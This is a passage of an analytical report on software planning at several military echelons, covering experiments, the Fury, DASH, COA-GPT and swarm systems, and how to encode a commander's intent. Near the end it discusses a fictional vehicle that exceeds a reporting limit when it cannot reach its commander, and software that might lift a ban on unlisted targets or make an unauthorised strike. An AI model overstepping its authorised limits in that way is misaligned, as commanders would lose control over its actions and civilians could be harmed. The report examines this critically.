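Commanders choose areas independently of one another, as do managers, so their areas may overlap. This can cause the same waste as two batteries firing at one dump. Black's training discouraged overlap by deducting points from managers that chose the same area. This is more flexible than a ban because managers can still double up when that is worth the penalty.

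The rule for re-planning is weaker. A manager waits for its units to arrive, so units delayed by the enemy would keep heading for the same area even if it was no longer worth reaching.

Black tested several combinations in 10,000 random games each, always against the same simple script, which controlled every unit directly. In the table below, a "mixed" level could switch between scripted and learned behaviours, using whichever it predicted would score best.

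| Commander | Manager | Operator | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Simple script | 94.5 |
| City-seeking script | City-seeking script | City-seeking script | −8.8 |
| Balanced script | Balanced script | Simple script | −151.7 |
| Balanced script | Balanced script | Mixed | −920.8 |
| Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | −948.6 |
| Learned | Learned | Learned | −1,669.9 |

The full hierarchy, with every level mixed, did far worse than the simple script without a hierarchy. Much of the drop seems to come from the lowest level, where replacing the simple operators with mixed ones lowered the score by about 770 points under the same scripted commander and manager. But even the simple operators scored about 250 points less under a commander and manager than without them.

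Black suggests that the levels' decisions may have conflicted, and that the training did not resemble the final games closely enough. He trained each level separately to keep the learning stable. The learned managers, for instance, practised only with operators that followed the simple script, and then had to direct operators that behaved differently.

An earlier experiment with two levels went better. Learned managers chose areas on a 10 by 10 board, and scripted units moved and fought. This hybrid averaged 490.0, and units that each learned for themselves averaged −603.4. Black gives the simple script's average as −0.9, although the five results he lists for it average 44.8. The hybrid scored far above either figure. However, each manager was tested on the same ten starting positions it had trained on. Black could not get the design to work with an unlimited supply of new positions, which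 is closer to what a real headquarters faces.

### Language models that direct other programs

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. A language model can fill this role using a written description of the situation, without first playing millions of practice games.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of agents built around language models to plan simulated air attacks. The designers fixed each agent's role in advance. A "Pathfinder" reads the commander's intent and proposes routes, and an "Analyst" estimates each route's chance of success, losses and duration. A "Planner" then writes a timetable of actions for the bombers and fighters. It tries to find the highest-value plan within the limits on resources, timing and the order of actions, which is the single-echelon problem stated formally above. Finally,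 a "Validator" checks the plan against fixed rules and sends details of any violation back to the Planner, which repairs the plan.

In the simulator, the team's plans succeeded 61.00 per cent of the time. Of the general-purpose models tested for comparison, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 49.33 per cent of the time and the worst 2.67 per cent. The defending side adapted as the attack developed, using a language model trained to predict where the aircraft would go.

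The attackers, however, had to follow their original plan to the end. Huang and colleagues set this rule so that the score would reflect the plan alone, but as a result the experiment did not test re-planning in flight. The hierarchy is also shallower than an army's, since all four agents work on one plan and the aircraft that receive it do no planning of their own. The Validator's rules can catch a bomber with too few missiles, but they do not test whether the plan serves the commander's purpose.

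In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) let the lower level decide how to carry out the tasks it was given. They tested this in a video game in which two teams of two fight to hold a zone for eight seconds. About twice a second, a language model, Gemma 3 27B, receives the state of the whole game and assigns each player on its team one of four skills: go to the zone, fight, defend the zone, or retreat for health. Each skill is a separate program trained by reinforcement learning over 10 million steps. It controls the player's movement and shooting 12.5 times a second, using only what that player can observe.

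The researchers compared this team with two others over 1,000 games per pairing. One followed a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules ranked by priority. The other used "flat" learning, in which a single program learned the whole game without separate skills.

| Match | First team won | Second team won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model v. hand-written rules | 46.4% | 51.5% | 2.1% |
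| Language model v. flat learning | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Hand-written rules v. flat learning | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |

The difference between the language model and the hand-written rules was not statistically significant. Both easily beat flat learning, so the advantage probably comes more from dividing up the work and coordinating the team than from the language model itself. Black's two-level experiment also suggests this, since his hybrid did much better than units that learned individually. Well-made rules are harder to beat, and in these studies a hierarchy with learned parts clearly did so only in Black's ten repeated scenarios.

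The flat learners fought best, with about two kills for every death. The hand-written team died about two and a half times for every kill but still won most of its games because its players held the zone. A commander who judged subordinates by their kills would have picked the wrong team. For much the same reason, two batteries can destroy less in total when both make the obvious choice.

Hösch and colleagues tested only one language model in one game. They suggest several reasons why the model did not beat the rules. It sometimes switched skills too early, and a switch could leave a player in a situation that had not come up in the new skill's training. The model also received the players' health and position, but not how well they were carrying out their current skill. It could re-plan every half second, but it had no direct signal that a task was nearly finished or that a player was stuck.

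## Which military systems already plan this way?

Several military systems already do part of this planning, but none is publicly known to have re-planned targets at several echelons in real operations. A company has shown a large AI model assigning tasks to smaller ones. American staffs have tried software that proposes courses of action, and Ukrainian crews use small groups of drones that divide an attack among themselves. Much of the evidence comes from the firms and press offices that promote these systems, so it deserves more caution than a published experiment.

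### A large model that gives orders to smaller ones

The closest thing to a chain of command made of software is Fury Orchestrator, a product of the Californian company Scout AI. In a demonstration reported in 2026, it directed a ground vehicle and several drones against a truck. According to Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, the mission passed through three layers of software:

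1. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) received a short command, planned the mission and divided it up.
2. Models with around 10 billion parameters, running on the vehicle and the drones, received the parts. Each worked as a separate agent.
3. Those smaller models sent commands to the software that steers the vehicle and flies the drones.

The vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched the drones. One flew into the unarmed truck and set off an explosive charge.

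Scout AI (2026) gives more detail about approval in a press release that appears to describe the same demonstration. A commander states the aim, and Fury draws up a plan and submits it to the commander before carrying it out. Fury then gives each machine its task in ordinary language. It also reads each vehicle's technical documentation and writes commands in the format that vehicle already accepts, so engineers do not have to rewrite the vehicle's software.

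Jacobs reports that the system carried out the attack without human intervention in real time. This fits Scout AI's account if the commander approved the plan at the start and nobody had to approve the explosion. The company describes the operator as "in the loop for supervision", which mixes two arrangements. A person in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can stop it. The commander seems to have been in the loop for the plan and at most on the loop for the strike.

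According to the company, Fury re-planned when one drone identified the truck, redirecting the other machines and working out the next steps. But the orchestrator made these changes for the whole group. Neither account describes a drone's own model choosing a different target or changing its task because the situation had changed. This is like the brigade commander in the earlier bridge example re-planning for her battalions while they wait for new orders.

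Scout AI also claims that Fury enforces limits on timing, priorities and "operational authorities", which sound like the inherited limits that a subordinate's plan must stay within. Scout AI does not explain how the software represents those limits or what the software does when no plan satisfies all of them.

The demonstration was a single success that the company chose to publicise. Neither account gives the number of attempts or reports whether the drones had to tell the truck apart from other vehicles. The company claims that Fury can work with poor communications, but offers no measurements. Communications matter in this system because the top level makes the changes, so a drone that loses contact may keep following an old plan.

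Jacobs quotes Scout AI's estimate that Fury needed at least another year of development before deployment. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, told reporters that the United States needs this kind of work to stay competitive, but added that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably. Scout AI intends to use Fury for logistics first and for autonomous weapons soon afterwards, according to OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock's Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war*.

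### The planning sprints at Nellis

The U.S. Air Force has tested planning software in a series of short experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). A squadron from Nellis Air Force Base runs the experiments in nearby Las Vegas. Software teams build tools in about two weeks, and military operators try them on invented battle problems. The tools propose courses of action, and people decide which to use.

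In the second sprint, in 2025, human staff and software each planned strikes on a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. The staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, making it about 400 times faster per plan. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme, admitted some of the plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

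The official account, Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, is more favourable and reports that the software was as accurate as people. Both accounts may be right, since human staffs also write plans that fail. In one case, 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force believes a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

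The volume of plans also makes them hard to check. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, an officer would have to weed out about 90 faulty plans per problem, and spotting subtle faults takes expertise.

### What the 97 per cent figure means

The third sprint, in the autumn of 2025, produced the result that advocates of planning software now quote most. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems that included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft after an attack on their own, and protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the Air Force's own figures:

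| | Time to produce courses of action | Share viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Under a minute | 97% (best tool only) |
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |

A viable plan is roughly one that could work with the available fuel, forces and time. The Air Force reported that the software produced no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output).

The comparison favours the software because it sets the best tool's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for human performance in general. Seven teams took part with their tools, six from industry and one from the Air Force. Henley gives no scores for the other tools or for the best human team, so readers cannot make a like-for-like comparison.

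The winning tool also had help from people. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on how well each missile or jammer worked. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained that the company behind the winning tool had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for its software. The tool's time of under a minute excludes this preparation, much as CADET's speed test excluded data entry.

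The human operators faced an unusually hard task. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved space, the sea and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They worked against the clock on unclassified imitations of their normal networks, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered what they had read. Ohlund's team wanted to put people under stress, which is partly realistic because war is stressful too. But we can infer little from the 48 per cent about how an experienced staff would do on a familiar problem.

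The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Since the software in the previous sprint had matched sensors badly to the weather, the later result is only weak evidence that developers have fixed that kind of mistake.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, was sceptical at first but came to find the tools useful. She called some of their output "80% solutions", usable starting points that still needed work. A 2026 War on the Rocks commentary likewise stresses that experienced operators had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the software's options unworkable.

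According to Ohlund, none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. The sprint tested part of one staff's planning, and no tool had to accept a mission from another tool or issue one.

### Passing one tool's output to the next

A larger experiment in May 2026 came nearer to that. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes how the Air Force joined tools from different developers into a sequence. Applied to the ferry in the earlier river example, it would work roughly like this:

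1. The first tool recommends what could be done about the ferry, such as sinking it or blocking its landing stage.
2. The second takes each of these effects and ranks the weapons or other means that could achieve it.
3. The third takes the best matches and adds whatever they need in support, such as refuelling aircraft or an attack on nearby air defences.

A person then chooses among the resulting plans. The Air Force calls the software that connects the tools an "orchestrator", but Henley describes it as letting different companies' programs exchange data. By that description, it does not divide up a mission the way Scout AI's large model did.

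The sequence also takes place within a single headquarters. The second tool receives a list of effects from the first, which is narrower than a mission with a purpose, and it has no subordinates. The experiment therefore shows that one machine's output can become another's input, but not that one echelon can command another.

The tools also don't change who holds engagement authority. Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace. The software lets the manager prepare such options, as a staff officer would, for a general who has that authority.

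There is little published evidence of benefit. Captain Adam Sochia estimated that his team could complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. That is one participant's impression, and his team had also had a week's practice. The organisers saw more and better courses of action in the second week, after developers had changed the software in response to the operators' complaints.

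The Air Force ran another two-week sprint in July 2026. According to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), it asked teams for tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. The government owns the connecting software, so competing companies can plug their tools into it. Edwards (2026) reports in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that organisers designed the sprint so that successful tools could later move to the classified networks that operators use.

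### An army tool for leaders at several echelons

The U.S. Army is testing COA-GPT (Course of Action Generative Pre-trained Transformer), a planner for leaders at different echelons. They can draw on a shared map to direct AI agents, and the software generates and compares options for them. The army's research laboratory took it to Project Convergence, a large army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. According to the army's account, published by the military media service DVIDS, the aim is to cut planning time from hours or days to seconds.

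This is closer to an army's nested structure than the Air Force's sequence of tools is, because a brigade and a battalion could in principle work from the same picture. But the account gives no performance figures, such as how many of the plans were sound, and does not report whether a lower echelon's plan fitted the one above or whether anyone changed a plan after the exercise began. The army calls COA-GPT a scientific platform and a testbed.

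Amar Marathe, who manages the project, says a major scientific hurdle is communicating intent to machines across a dispersed team of soldiers and systems. The shared map is meant to reduce misunderstandings. Leaders still set the intent, so the arrangement seems to consist of human echelons assisted by software.

### Agent Network and the choice of options

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, would bring AI agents into the work of commanders around the world. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options within seconds. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Lumbra, one of the companies involved, supplies software for coordinating agents.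 The project also builds on work by Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's Maven Smart System.

The Pentagon states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". On this account, people delegate searching and preparing options but keep the decision. Yet preparing options can involve much of the narrowing that human staffs do. If the agents reduce 40 candidate targets to five, the commander makes the final choice without seeing the other 35. The announcement does not explain how the agents rank options, how many they show, or whether a commander can see what they left out.

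The project's scope may also be wider than the announcement suggests. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office says on its website that Agent Network covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. Software could help with every stage without choosing targets, so the two descriptions are compatible, but neither specifies which tasks agents will perform after a commander has decided.

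In the announcement, the Pentagon promises rigorous testing but gives no results. Defense One (2026) reported at the launch that concerns persisted about the power and governance of software agents. The Pentagon also does not disclose whether an agent serving one headquarters can give tasks to agents at a lower one, which would make the network nested.

### Small swarms in Ukraine

The strongest evidence from war concerns the lowest level, where a few drones divide up an attack. In the strict sense, a drone swarm is a group of drones that communicate and coordinate with one another after launch. By September 2025, Ukrainian forces had carried out swarm attacks for much of the previous year, according to *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. Its sources were a senior Ukrainian officer and Swarmer, which makes the software.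 Analysts called it the first known routine use of swarms in combat. Israel had used a swarm in Gaza in 2021 to look for rocket crews, though it is unclear how those drones communicated.

In a typical Ukrainian mission, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two drones with explosives follow. The drones decide between them which one will strike and when, according to The Decoder. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reported that Swarmer's software had controlled up to eight drones in operations and 25 in tests. Jamming affects the drones less because they communicate over short distances, but at one stage they exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network.

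Accounts differ on what the operator decides. According to The Decoder, a person marks an area to attack and the drones work out the rest. Swarmer's American chief executive, Alex Fink, described two other methods to AFP in an article The Standard published as *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*. Either the drones fly to an area by themselves and human pilots take over for the attack, or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Fink said the technology could not yet be trusted to judge "what's a valid target".

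The difference matters because marking an area can amount to letting the software add targets that fit a description, which means it must recognise a military vehicle by itself. A second Ukrainian system, Pasika, follows the more restrictive pattern. Its drones fly to an area and circle until they are told to strike targets that the operator has identified, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*.

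Ukrainian officials are more cautious about progress than the phrase "routine use" suggests. Danylo Tsvok, who heads a defence ministry AI centre, told AFP that swarms were still "in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, described the existing projects as small but growing. They may have meant swarms of dozens or hundreds of drones, while the Wall Street Journal was describing groups of three. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the war's most overused words and says people routinely apply it to large Russian Shahed drone raids.

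### Russian and Chinese systems

Russia's V2U attack drone can re-plan in a simple way. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which marks its place in the order of attack. The first drone attacks the most important target, the second attacks the next most important, and so on. If the second drone sees the first miss, it takes over that target, like the second gun battery in the earlier example.

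According to The Straits Times, a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same. Dividing targets among weapons does not require a language model or much communication. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service for more than 20 years, can spread a salvo across targets in order of priority.

Russian official sources claim much more for the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed. An article in the defence ministry's magazine describes groups of 20 to 30 drones that divide reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles among themselves, according to TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses*. It claims that such groups overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400 per cent in February 2026, without clearly explaining what the percentage measures. TASS is a state agency, and its report includes no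 independent confirmation of the claim. A large raid could overwhelm defences by numbers alone, so an overload would not prove that the drones were coordinating.

Chinese military procurement documents cited by War on the Rocks present AI decision support partly as a remedy for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. That would be a reason to give software more of the planning than a force with confident junior officers might. But a wish to buy such software does not show that it works, which echelon would use it or who would approve its plans, so the documents cannot settle whether Chinese forces have nested planners.

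### Which parts exist

| System | What people delegate | Level | Who approves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fury Orchestrator | Planning, giving tasks to machines, changing the plan | One commander's vehicles and drones | Commander approves the plan, apparently not the final strike | Company demonstration |
| Nellis tools | Proposing actions, weapons and courses of action | An air battle staff | Human staff and commanders | Air Force experiments |
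| COA-GPT | Generating and comparing options | Leaders at several echelons | Apparently those leaders | Army experiment without published results |
| Agent Network | Scanning data and preparing options | Major regional commands | Commanders | Government announcement |
| Swarmer and Pasika | Routes, and in some modes the timing and division of strikes | A few drones under one operator | Operator chooses the targets or marks the area | Reported use in war |
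| V2U | Taking over a target after a miss | A single drone in a group | Not stated | Press description |

Fury has several layers of software and changes its own plan, but it was still in development when Scout AI demonstrated it. Ukraine has used drone swarms in combat, but the drones coordinate at only one level, and the company behind the main system insists that people choose the targets. The staff tools work at higher echelons and only make proposals.

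A public case of the full arrangement would resemble the river example with software at each level. After the bridge fell, the division's planner would change the brigade's mission, the brigade's planner would drop the traffic control post and seek approval for the ferry, and the drones would pick new targets within the brigade's limits. Secret systems may already do this. The Air Force wants its tools to become small services that plug into a larger command system, and in its tests at Nellis so far, a person has chosen among the plans at the end.

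## Can a commander's intent be put in a form a machine will follow?

Software can follow the parts of a commander's intent that someone writes down as limits, priorities or deadlines. It is much less clear whether software can work out what the commander left unsaid, such as which losses she would find unacceptable. Human officers often fail at this too, so a fair test of a machine has to use their performance as the baseline.

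### How often officers match their commander's intent

The 34 per cent figure mentioned earlier comes from Lawrence Shattuck's research with four U.S. Army battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back.

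The company commanders then received two reports of changed circumstances. In one, they could no longer complete their task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the other, they had completed their task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders had already said what they would expect in each case. Shattuck thought the written intent gave enough guidance for both.

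Sixteen officers each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in total. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53 per cent, as matching their intent, but Shattuck excluded six of these. Three officers had reached the expected decision only by misreading the information. Another three had chosen something substantially different, which the battalion commander accepted because they were "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent.

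Both figures come from only 16 officers. The stricter one matters more to a commander who has to predict what her subordinates will do because other units are relying on it, but the looser one may be enough if she only wants a sensible response.

The officers who matched their commander's intent had referred to the written statement and thought about neighbouring units. Those who missed it generally had not referred to the statement. Some of them stuck to their assigned task even when nearby events threatened the battalion's larger goal, and some understood terms such as "delay" differently from their commander. Software could avoid some of these mistakes, since developers can make a program check the intent before every decision and give every program the same definition of "delay".

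The company commanders had served under their battalion commander for anywhere from a week to 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but it gives some reason to doubt that knowing the commander reliably fills the gaps in an order.

### What a written intent leaves out

Writing more does not necessarily close those gaps. The researcher Gary Klein collected 97 statements of intent, ranging from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck describes a brigade commander whose long statement was mostly about method, with tasks for each unit. When a battalion commander later asked what his unit's mission was, the brigade commander picked out one job and explained that another unit could not get through without it. A program given only the written statement could not have determined that this job took priority.

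In the river example, the corps wants to stop supplies from crossing for 48 hours. An experienced officer infers much more from this. She knows from training that the intent covers a ferry as well as a bridge, and that ammunition matters more than food because the division is about to attack. She also knows that her superiors would rather let a few trucks across than drown the passengers on a crowded ferry, even if nobody has written that down.

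Some omissions are easy to repair. Enloe, in *Designing for Doctrine*, points out that a pilot told to fly in formation does not need to be told not to hit the leader. A drone does need that rule, but an engineer can write it once and reuse it. Omissions nobody has thought of are more dangerous, and the instructions could easily fail to cover a car ferry pressed into military service.

### Five ways to give intent to software

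McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, describe a future planning program that officers could guide in several ways. They could state an objective, sketch on a board, forbid certain actions, change the importance of different goals, or highlight part of a plan and call it "good" or "bad". The paper is a vision by U.S. Army researchers, illustrated with fictional soldiers, and reports no test. But the methods it describes can be compared by applying them to the ferry:

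| Form | What the division might give the brigade's software |
|---|---|
| Plain language | "Stop supplies from crossing the river until our attack is over." |
| Drawing on a map | A line along ten kilometres of river, marked "no crossing" |
| Hard limit | Never attack a vessel with civilians on board |
| Numerical weights | Plus 10 points for stopping a convoy, minus 3 for each expected civilian death |
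| Worked examples | Twenty old plans, each marked "acceptable" or "unacceptable" |

Plain language is the only form in the table that gives the purpose, so it covers the ferry even though nobody foresaw it. But planning software usually needs goals and limits in a more exact form, and translating the intent into that form can introduce errors.

Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, tested this translation with the board game Risk. Players placed their troops and scored six goals from −100 to 100, such as how much they wanted to fight battles. They also chose up to eight constraints, then described their strategy in ordinary prose. The researchers trained a small language model on about a thousand of these examples. They then compared how well it, other people and ChatGPT could work out the goals and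 constraints from 30 new descriptions:

| Interpreter | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model did best but still got fewer than half the goals right. The researchers sorted the scores for each goal into five bands, so random guessing would get about 1.2 of the six goals right. The human participants were recruited online and given a short tutorial, and ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the result is weak evidence about trained officers or current models. The task may also have been easier than reading a real order, because the players filled in the goals and constraints before writing their descriptions and may have reused the wording.

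Even a perfect translator can only express what the planning software represents. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that, for a shooting game, "eliminate bot b1" could be translated into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, but "hide under a staircase" and "go through a portal" could not. The formal version of the game covered weapons, ammunition and health, so it presumably had no staircases or portals. Similarly, if the brigade's software represents trucks and bridges but not passengers, no one can tell it to attack the ferry only if no civilians are on board.

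A drawing on a map marks the exact area. The line includes the ferry crossing three kilometres downstream, and everyone with the map sees the same line, which is part of the appeal of the shared map in the army's COA-GPT planner. But the line doesn't show why crossings matter, so a machine following it would treat a boat carrying refugees the same as one carrying shells. Someone has to add the exceptions in another form.

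Hard limits are easier to check. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes "invariant" goals, which must hold at all times, from "transient" goals, which the system tries to reach. Sparing civilian vessels is an invariant goal, while stopping tonight's convoy is a transient one. But a limit cannot express how much the commander wants something, and it can be hard to apply when the facts are uncertain. If a drone cannot see inside a ferry's cabin and its software must be certain that no civilians are on board, it may never be able to attack. Allowing it to attack without certainty requires somebody to choose an acceptable chance that a civilian is on board, such as 5 per cent.

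**Numerical weights** can express trade-offs. With the weights in the table, the software would attack a ferry if the expected civilian deaths were two (10 − 6 = 4), but not if they were four (10 − 12 = −2). Raising the convoy's value to 20 would make it attack in both cases. A large enough military gain can always outweigh a finite penalty, so a legal prohibition should be a hard limit. In the notation used earlier, a weight changes Vₖ, the score the planner maximises, while a limit removes plans from Cₖ.

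Weights can also hide moral judgements. With these numbers, a convoy is worth just over three civilian lives. A commander who would never sign an order that stated that trade-off might approve the weights without noticing it.

Worked examples can capture preferences that a commander finds hard to put into words, but they don't include the reasons for them. If most of the unacceptable plans happened to involve boats, the software might learn to avoid targeting boats, even a ferry carrying only ammunition. McDowell and colleagues expect that some of what their program learned from people would not lead to effective, stable behaviour, and want trained leaders to control when it learns and from whom.

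No single form is enough, so a practical system would probably combine them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for civilian AI agents, represents intent as a record with separate entries for the goal, constraints, authority, policies, context, success criteria and timing. Keeping authority separate from the goal would help with the ferry. The goal gives the brigade a reason to stop the ferry, but the authority entry would show that only the division can approve a target not on the list. If the record is ambiguous, the system can ask for clarification, use a cautious default or refer the matter to a person.

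### Building intent into the software

*Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense by Annett and Giordano (2026) of the U.S. National Defense University, proposes putting a commander's intent into software before an operation begins. The approach, called SYNTHComm, translates the commander's authority into constraints and weights that persist throughout the operation. Annett and Giordano object to relying on a person to approve each strike at the end, because software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets by then, leaving that person with few real choices. They also argue that asking for approval at every step would be too slow.

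The mathematical idea resembles an audio equaliser, which turns some frequencies up and others down. A(f) represents the system's behaviour, split by how quickly its parts change. Slow parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, and fast parts include reactions to local events. W(f) sets how strongly each part affects what the system does, and applying it to A(f) gives S(f), the resulting behaviour. The article is inconsistent about S(f), which the caption to its diagram defines as "supervisory constraints".

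In the river example, the aim of stopping supplies would be a slow component, and reacting to the trucks as they board the ferry would be a fast one. Giving the fast components more weight would make the brigade's software quicker to pursue the ferry, while giving them less would keep it closer to the original plan. However, how fast something changes does not determine its importance. Passengers may board or leave within minutes, and their presence matters more than almost anything else. Tracking the ferry and sinking it are both fast reactions, but only sinking it needs the division's approval, so the weights would have to work alongside limits that distinguish between the two.

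It is also unclear who would set the weights. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes that system architects write the underlying logic, operational commanders set the mission parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors override or halt the system. Under this division, the commander would seem to choose the penalty for civilian deaths, but the architects would decide which quantities have a weight at all. If they left out passengers, the commander could not set a weight for them.

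Nested command makes this harder. Limits from several echelons are easy to combine because a plan must obey all of them, but combining weights is difficult. If the corps sets a penalty of 3 for each expected civilian death, and a brigade commander whose troops are under fire wants to use 1, the software could take the higher figure, the more recent one or an average, and each might produce a different attack. One sensible rule would be to treat the superior's figure as a minimum, but Annett and Giordano do not discuss how to combine weights from different commanders.

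Persistent weights could help prevent objective drift, in which an agent's working goal gradually departs from the one it was given, but they would also persist after the commander's purpose had changed. Suppose the corps commander decides at noon to capture the ferry and use it for her own troops. The weights would keep favouring an attack on it until somebody changed them, and if the radio is down, the brigade may not receive the new purpose. An officer might see friendly engineers heading for the ferry and guess that the plan had changed. Software would need some way to draw the same conclusion.

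Other designs offer partial remedies. The Agent Operating System keeps the original intent fixed and stores revised interpretations or plans as separate versions. Once contact returned, the brigade and division could compare versions to see whether they were working from the same one. The timing entry could also make an intent expire after 48 hours. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), a design for mobile phone networks, gives the software more freedom. A language model turns the operator's intent into settings for an optimiser, and can revise the requirements if the constraints become impossible to meet. In the brigade, software with that freedom might lift the ban on unlisted targets if it could not meet every constraint.

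Annett and Giordano offer arguments for their model but no test of it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) adds mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation and records that auditors can inspect. The checkpoints would leave some decisions to people but bring back some of the delay. *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) applies the model to the U.S. Army's planning process by defining roles for commanders, staffs and software at each stage. This makes the proposal more concrete but does not show that software will follow the commander's intent.

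### Does a machine need to understand the intent?

Annett and Giordano themselves wrote in 2025 that AI systems could not yet accurately interpret intent. Their proposal partly avoids the problem by having people do much of the interpreting beforehand. But a commander's intent matters most in events nobody planned for, such as the one involving the ferry, which people could have put on the target list if they had foreseen it.

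This is the best reason to think that intent depends on a subordinate who understands it. That subordinate can see that a ferry now does the job of a bridge, and that sinking the ferry might defeat another of the commander's purposes. Trust is a related concern. Ben Jensen, a professor of strategic studies quoted by C4ISRNET, called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether it was compatible with moving choices from individuals to algorithms.

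Others argue that reliable behaviour within limits is enough. Enloe wants drone swarms to take mission-type orders, with each drone following simple rules. He draws on a model of flocking birds in which each bird avoids collisions, adjusts its velocity and stays near the others. No drone needs to know about the whole swarm, so the swarm can survive losses and jamming. These rules suit tasks such as patrolling an area, but they would not help a drone decide whether to attack a ferry.

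Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take a position between these two. They accept that people and machines cannot trust each other, but think a commander can have confidence in a machine that has been trained and certified for its task. They draw on an earlier assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines, where the answer is "yes" for competence and accepting risk, "no" for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for intent, shared understanding, orders and initiative. They also suggest that once a commander has expressed her intent in a form a machine can process, the machine could divide its mission among other machines.

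The paper's main example is a fictional driverless vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but its message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway to save time, and the commander approves once she hears about it.

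Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's decision to go ahead as disciplined initiative. Going ahead was right because the 5 per cent figure was there to keep the commander informed, and a slightly longer drive put few other people at risk. But the same reasoning could lead the brigade's software to make an unauthorised attack on the ferry, because it is about to leave, the division cannot be reached, and sinking the ferry would serve the purpose. The rule about unlisted targets exists to stop the brigade from acting alone. A machine therefore needs to be told which limits it may exceed when communications fail, and that information is part of the commander's intent.

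People could label each limit as firm or flexible in advance. Conformity would then be enough for many tasks, including the detour. But the software would be more cautious than a good officer, because it would have to let the ferry go whenever the division was out of contact. Many commanders would accept that caution for attacks that might kill civilians. To do more safely, the software would need to recognise exceptions that nobody had labelled, and the fictional vehicle is not evidence that a machine can do this.

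### Tests of language models

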